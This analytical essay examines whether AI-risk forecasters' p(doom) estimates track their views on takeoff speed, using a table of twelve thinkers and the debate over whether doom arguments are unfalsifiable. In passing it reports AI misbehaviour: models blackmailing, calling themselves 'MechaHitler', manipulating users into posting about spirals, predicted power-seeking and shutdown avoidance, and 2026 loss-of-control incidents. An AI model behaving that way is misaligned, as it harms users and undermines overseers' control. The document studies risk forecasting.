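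Only the 2020 survey and the institute's eight-week project collected both views related to takeoff speed and estimates of total risk from the same people. The survey shows a change in the views related to speed but not in the risk estimates. Risk estimates did change during the project, but eight weeks is a short time to change one's mind about takeoff, and nobody gave that as a reason for a new forecast.

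The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of experts that it surveys repeatedly. A panel like this could provide the missing evidence if researchers asked its members in each round how likely a fast takeoff is, and how likely catastrophe is after a fast takeoff and after a slow one.

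## What each pattern suggests about the reasoning

The table sets out the record for twelve people. An empty cell means that there is no known statement to put in it.

| Person | Earlier view of takeoff | Later view of takeoff | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Reason given for the change | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2008: one project's AI improves itself; two years would be fast enough | 2021: normal growth, then a sudden end | Early 2010s: about 50% for doom, as he later recalled | 2022: close to 100% that misaligned AI kills everyone | OpenAI's founding, slow alignment research, opaque AI | Rose for other reasons |
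| Soares | 2018: a new system might pass all human knowledge in an afternoon | 2025: generality came by degrees | 2021: 77% for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 2025: no number; building superhuman AI soon would be a death sentence | | Stayed pessimistic as his view of takeoff softened |
| Christiano | 2018: probably slow | 2023: events favour slow | 2019: failing to align AI makes the future 10% worse | 2023: 15% for takeover by AI that humans build | | No clear change in either |
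| Carlsmith | 2021: an open question | | 2021: 5% for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 2022: above 10%, same question | The 5% implied too little fear once such AI existed | Rose for other reasons |
| Ngo | Before the GPT models: closer to Yudkowsky | 2026: gradual | | 2023: 31% for AI takeover or catastrophic misuse | 2021: governments would do too little | Rose in 2021 by an unknown amount, for other reasons |
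| Shah | 2019: gradual | 2025: gradual | 2019: 5% for extinction from misalignment if longtermists act | 2021: 5%, same question | | No clear change in either |
| Garfinkel | Before about 2018: less sceptical of a sudden jump | 2020: more sceptical | | 2022: low-to-mid single digits for AI catastrophe | | May have followed takeoff |
| Bostrom | 2014: fast or moderate likelier than slow | 2024: slow and medium more credible | | 2024: higher, counting dangers besides AI; no number | | Unknown for AI alone |
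| Kokotajlo | 2021: about a year, in a story | 2023: faster than in the story | 2021: 65% for existential catastrophe by 2070 | 2023: about 80%, then 70%, for doom | For the fall: experts, politicians and the public took the risk seriously | Fell for other reasons |
| Aschenbrenner | 2021: "foom" very unlikely | 2024: an intelligence explosion soon | 2021: 0.5% for existential catastrophe by 2070 | | | Unknown |
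| MacAskill | | 2025: "massive acceleration" | 2022: about 3% for takeover by misaligned AI this century | 2025: 1–10% for AI takeover, depending on the wording | | No visible change |
| Alexander | | 2026: median of four years from AGI to AI smarter than the top geniuses | 2023: about a third that AI kills everyone | 2026: 20% that the first AIs people can't stop want to eliminate humanity | Friendly language models; AI may help with alignment | Probably fell for other reasons |

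Nobody in the table lowered a numerical estimate because they had come to expect a slower takeoff. This is weak evidence against the importance of speed, because about half of the twelve changed their view of takeoff, and of those only Kokotajlo gave numbers both before and after.

### When the estimate follows takeoff speed

If someone's estimate falls when they come to expect a slower takeoff, speed was probably an important part of their case. Garfinkel comes closest to this pattern, but there is no early number to compare. Shah's record is better evidence, even though his view hardly moved. He gave his 70% figure for a sudden jump back in 2019, so he can't have made it up to explain a later change of mind.

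Explanations people give afterwards are less reliable. Someone who has abandoned a belief may remember it as the main support for their old estimate, partly because that makes the change look reasonable. It's also hard for outsiders to tell which beliefs mattered. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel originally meant to say that some dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He then realised he wasn't at all sure he could defend the claim that the beliefs he had picked were the main ones.

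### When the estimate moves for other reasons

Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo both changed their estimates partly because of how seriously people were taking the problem. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the opening of Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post of April 2022, which said that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". A year later Kokotajlo lowered his estimate because people were trying harder than he had expected. Other people can check reasons like these, so a reader who thinks that governments have since lost interest can reverse Kokotajlo's reduction without knowing his other views.

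The influence of mood on an estimate is harder to check. Carlsmith describes how, after trying a new AI model, many people who weren't worried before often become much more worried. This makes sense if the model is better than they expected, or if they have learned something else, such as that experts are quitting their jobs over the risk. But if they already expected a model that good, they haven't learned much, and their new estimate mostly reflects how using the model felt.

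People may also shift their estimates toward the opinions around them. One commenter suspected that social pressure had helped keep Carlsmith's original estimate as low as 5%, and found it a little suspicious that he later moved in the same direction as everyone else. As evidence against this theory, the commenter noted that Carlsmith revised his estimate before the biggest shift in opinion, which began with the release of ChatGPT. The commenter also admitted that a theory about social pressure is "worryingly difficult" to disprove. If Carlsmith had kept his 5%, somebody could have blamed social pressure for that too.

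Some estimates rise because the person starts counting more dangers. The economics writer Noah Smith gave a much higher p(doom) when he returned to Liron Shapira's podcast, Doom Debates. He told Shapira that his old number had mainly covered the long-term danger from superintelligence, which he still thought was small because a superintelligence would have so little reason to kill people.

An estimate can also fall because the person stops counting an outcome as bad. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, described a future in which people gradually hand power to AIs whose values later drift from human values, and he called it somewhat likely and "very bad". He later said he had chosen his words poorly and mainly objected to AIs seizing power by force. He thought a willing and legal handover would probably be good or at least neutral. He still largely agreed with his old account of what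 might happen. Anyone who made the same distinction could report a much lower p(doom) while expecting the same future.

### Liam Robins's two estimates

The blogger Liam Robins published an itemised estimate in 2025 and revised it in 2026, so readers can see what changed. Robins starts with eleven claims that Shapira collected. One is that AI won't try to conquer the universe. Anyone who rejects all eleven should expect doom. Robins gives each claim a probability and combines the probabilities into an "inside view".

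In 2025 Robins then multiplied the inside view by three factors: 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't seem worried either. Multiplied together, these come to 0.09. The 2026 essay gives the original result as 3.38%, from an inside view of about 37.5%, but a copy of the original essay on the Effective Altruism Forum gives 2.76%, from an inside view of 30.63%. The factors are the same, so Robins must have changed the inside view at some point.

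With this method, evidence about AI could hardly change the estimate. Even if Robins had become certain of doom on the inside view, the final number would have been only 9%. Robins also made an arithmetic mistake by multiplying the probability by the three numbers, which Robins called Bayes factors. Bayes factors should multiply the odds, which would have turned 37.5% into about 5.1% and wouldn't have capped the answer at 9%.

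In 2026 Robins dropped the factors for failed predictions and unworried insiders, and gave superforecasters 60% of the weight instead of multiplying by 0.2:

0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

The 0.88% is the superforecasters' median for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. With the old method, the new inside view of 42.22% would have given 3.8%. The new method accounts for 12 to 14 of the 14 percentage points by which the estimate rose, depending on which change one counts first. The estimate is still sensitive to the superforecasters' weight, which Robins calls largely arbitrary. It would be about 9% if that weight were 80%, and about 26% if it were 40%.

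Robins had become more hopeful about the part of the argument closest to takeoff speed. In 2025 Robins gave people a 20% chance of noticing a misaligned AI and stopping it from taking over. By 2026 companies had lost control of AI systems in several well-publicised incidents, none of which led to catastrophe. Robins took these as a sign that the danger would grow gradually, and raised the chance to 30%. Robins's estimate of catastrophe rose about fivefold even though Robins thought the news about takeoff was good.

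Before calculating the risk in 2025, Robins already believed it was between 1% and 5%, and warned readers to be suspicious of a calculation that landed in the middle of that range. One reader guessed that Robins might have chosen different factors if the inside view had come out differently.

Robins's inside view is also open to Soares's objection that multiplying many steps pushes the answer down. Nuño Sempere, a sceptic about high estimates, lists that bias as one possible reason breakdowns like Carlsmith's give low numbers. Another is that people's overall judgements are too high.

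Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone with the same records could check his figure. Readers can check Robins's multiplication, but they have no records for checking the probabilities Robins multiplied. Publishing the steps still helped, because it let Robins and everyone else see how much the discounts lowered the estimate.

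### When the estimate stays the same

Soares and Yudkowsky have stayed about as pessimistic as they were in 2021 and 2022, although Soares now finds a gradual takeoff more plausible. Their argument may hold at any takeoff speed, as they say it does, or they may not be responding to evidence at all. They may also have changed their minds in ways that barely show in percentages near 100%. Going from 99% to 98% roughly halves the odds of catastrophe, as does going from 50% to 33%, but hardly anyone would notice the first change.

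Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the strongest case for that last explanation in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. They replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book because it is the closest thing to a standard case for doom.

Barnett and colleagues think that if the theory is about modern training methods, it should predict something about the AI those methods have already produced, though they don't need to see a hostile superintelligence before believing in one. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its aims, because its developers trained it to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that this reasoning could explain away anybody's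 good behaviour. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares listed cases of AI behaving badly, such as a model that resorted to blackmail and one that called itself "MechaHitler". They said these looked just like what one would expect from AI with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues think such behaviour is rare and looks distinctly human. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted language models, or that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly, but have always said afterwards that their theory was compatible with what happened.

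Barnett and colleagues treat the book's answer about slow takeoff as another example. In the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to unfriendly dragons that people try to enslave, and which will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether slow-growing dragons would be easier to make safe, because dragons don't exist. They point instead to language models, which became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, found problems and fixed them. They expect the same process to work on AI of middling power, and give Microsoft as an example of that level of power, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world.

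The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is good evidence that people can fix problems they can see and survive. It is weaker evidence about an AI that hides its aims until it can win. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, points out that no current model could take over, so one that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. S.K. also disputes that the bad behaviour is all humanlike, citing a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals and got its users to post about them. And human drives aren't very reassuring, since plenty of humans have supported genocide. These are fair points, but if bad behaviour supports the theory and good behaviour doesn't count against it, S.K. has partly confirmed the complaint that the theory is unfalsifiable.

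Kokotajlo gave a better answer when Barnett made an earlier version of the complaint. He said that a theory can only be unfalsifiable compared with another theory. If Yudkowsky and the optimists expect the same things to happen until it's too late, observation can't refute the optimists either, and the lack of a test is no reason to side with them. He added that MIRI had disagreed with most people about a testable question, whether human-level AI was coming at all. Many of those people now accept that it is, and say instead that it won't kill anyone.

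Another commenter objected that the two sides aren't always in the same position, because a prediction without a date can be proved right but never wrong. Kokotajlo replied that each day without the event is still slight evidence against the prediction. That's true, but the evidence is only useful if the person has said roughly when to expect the event.

Yudkowsky argues in his defence that it can be easier to predict where something will end up than how it will get there. Someone playing a strong chess program can predict that they will lose without being able to predict its moves. Barnett called this a cop-out. People who predict the climate in 2100 can usually say something about 2040. The chess comparison also assumes that AI is playing against humanity and wants to win, which is what the two sides disagree about.

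Barnett and colleagues also criticize the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution could influence people's motives only through their genes, which contain far less information than their brains, whereas training adjusts every part of an AI's network. They think this gives developers much finer control. A commenter answered that developers choose a fairly simple measure of success and a standard rule for making changes, not the individual adjustments. Both the measure and the rule would easily fit in a strand of DNA. Being able to change every number in a network doesn't help much if nobody knows which numbers would produce the right motives.

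The critics' complaint is strongest against near-certainty. General arguments that something much smarter than people could be dangerous long predate deep learning, and they are enough to make catastrophe a serious possibility. An estimate of 95% or more also requires evidence that catastrophe is likely, and Yudkowsky and Soares have given little evidence that their better-informed critics wouldn't also have expected to see. But Barnett and colleagues haven't shown that the risk is low. Barnett himself once put the chance of human extinction from AI at something like "<20%", which still allows for a very large risk.

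Yudkowsky's history also counts against the claim that nothing affects his estimate. Under Carlsmith's rule, a consistent person can't expect to become more worried on average. If Yudkowsky was at 50% in the early 2010s and thought there was a 40% chance of the kind of news that would take him to 99%, his estimate should have averaged about 17% across the other 60% of possibilities. So either he could have become much more hopeful without that news, or he should have been more worried to begin with.

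### What would change their minds

Yudkowsky named one test in advance, in a 2016 remark about the Turing test, but nobody can apply it yet and it mostly concerns takeoff. That year he also listed developments that might save humanity, but he didn't say how anyone would recognise them.

In a reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had put the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%, Max Harms predicted that AI systems would soon try to gather power and avoid shutdown in small ways. He expected their first serious thoughts of taking over to sound benevolent, perhaps as a plan to help all of humanity instead of one user. If more capable AI did neither, that should count against his view. But he also wrote that he wouldn't believe today's models were aligned even if every test went well. An AI that talked about helping everyone would also fit his prediction, though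 it might be sincere.

Barnett and colleagues imply that they would be more worried if people caught ordinary AI systems plotting mass murder. They don't say how many cases it would take, or whether a plot in a laboratory test would count. Barnett says he avoids detailed scenarios because he thinks the range of possible futures gets harder to map the further ahead he looks. That is a sensible reason for not predicting much, but it leaves few predictions to judge him on, and he can't easily fault MIRI for making few predictions too.

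The loss-of-control incidents of 2026 illustrate the problem. They were more serious than the cases in the book, and someone who shares Harms's view could say that Harms had expected them. Robins found them somewhat reassuring because they came early enough for people to react. Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible risks were ones with precedents in existing AI, such as cheating to get a high score, so they could also say that the incidents fit their view. None of them had said beforehand how much such incidents should change an estimate.

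The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project made their reasoning easier to check by writing down beforehand how the answers to their questions would change their estimates. If an answer comes and someone's estimate doesn't move as they said it would, anyone can see that.

Bets can also show what people expect, but they are awkward when one side thinks everyone may be dead before they are settled. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Mechanize essay, two people discussed a bet in which the sceptic would pay at once and the worried person would repay more in about nine years if the world was still normal. The sceptic estimated that investments might nearly double in that time, and that there was a 25% chance he would never be repaid for unrelated reasons. Allowing for both, he would need back about 2.6 times his stake. The bet also couldn't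 show whether the worried person expected doom or success, because money would be worth little to them if AI made everyone rich.

### Who publishes an estimate

People who publish estimates aren't a random sample of those who have thought about the risk, and some of the most worried dislike giving one. Harms says he detests the "P(doom)" meme. He thinks it combines how dangerous superintelligence would be with whether people will build it, and MIRI's greatest hope is that they will stop. When Shapira asked Harlan Stewart, who also works at MIRI, his standard question, Stewart wanted to separate the overall chance that superintelligence kills everyone from the chance of disaster if somebody built it now. A political agreement could greatly reduce the first number without changing the second. If Stewart's colleagues published only the second, they would appear not to respond to good news.

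Large changes in estimates get more attention than small ones. Shapira treated Smith's new number as breaking news because he rarely sees a prominent thinker change their mind that much. Someone who thinks about the subject for a year and keeps the same estimate is less likely to be invited back, so the public record probably makes changes of mind look bigger and more common than they are.

People also leave the field. Someone who decides the risk is tiny has little reason to keep working on it or to update their estimate. One commenter argued that anyone who thinks nothing can help might as well do something else too. If both groups leave, the researchers who remain will tend to think the risk is large but that they can reduce it. Their average estimate could stay the same for years even if many individuals changed their minds.

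Those who stay may not feel free to say what they think. After an episode involving an organisation called Resolution, Ngo wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that he wouldn't be any less vocal himself, but he thought such episodes made it risky for younger researchers, and those with less money, to follow the truth wherever it led. Ngo has a reputation and no employer who might object, so he is more likely than most to appear in a table like the one above.

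A job or a cause gives people a reason to prefer one answer. It would be awkward for Barnett and his co-authors, who run Mechanize, and Yudkowsky, who campaigns for a worldwide ban, to adopt each other's views. Carlsmith now owns shares in Anthropic. But people also choose jobs and causes that suit what they already believe, and one reader who knew the Mechanize founders' earlier writing said they had held similar views well before they started the company. Working at an AI company also doesn't always stop people from speaking about the danger. According to Robins, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July 2026 statement asking the US government to help control the pace of progress.
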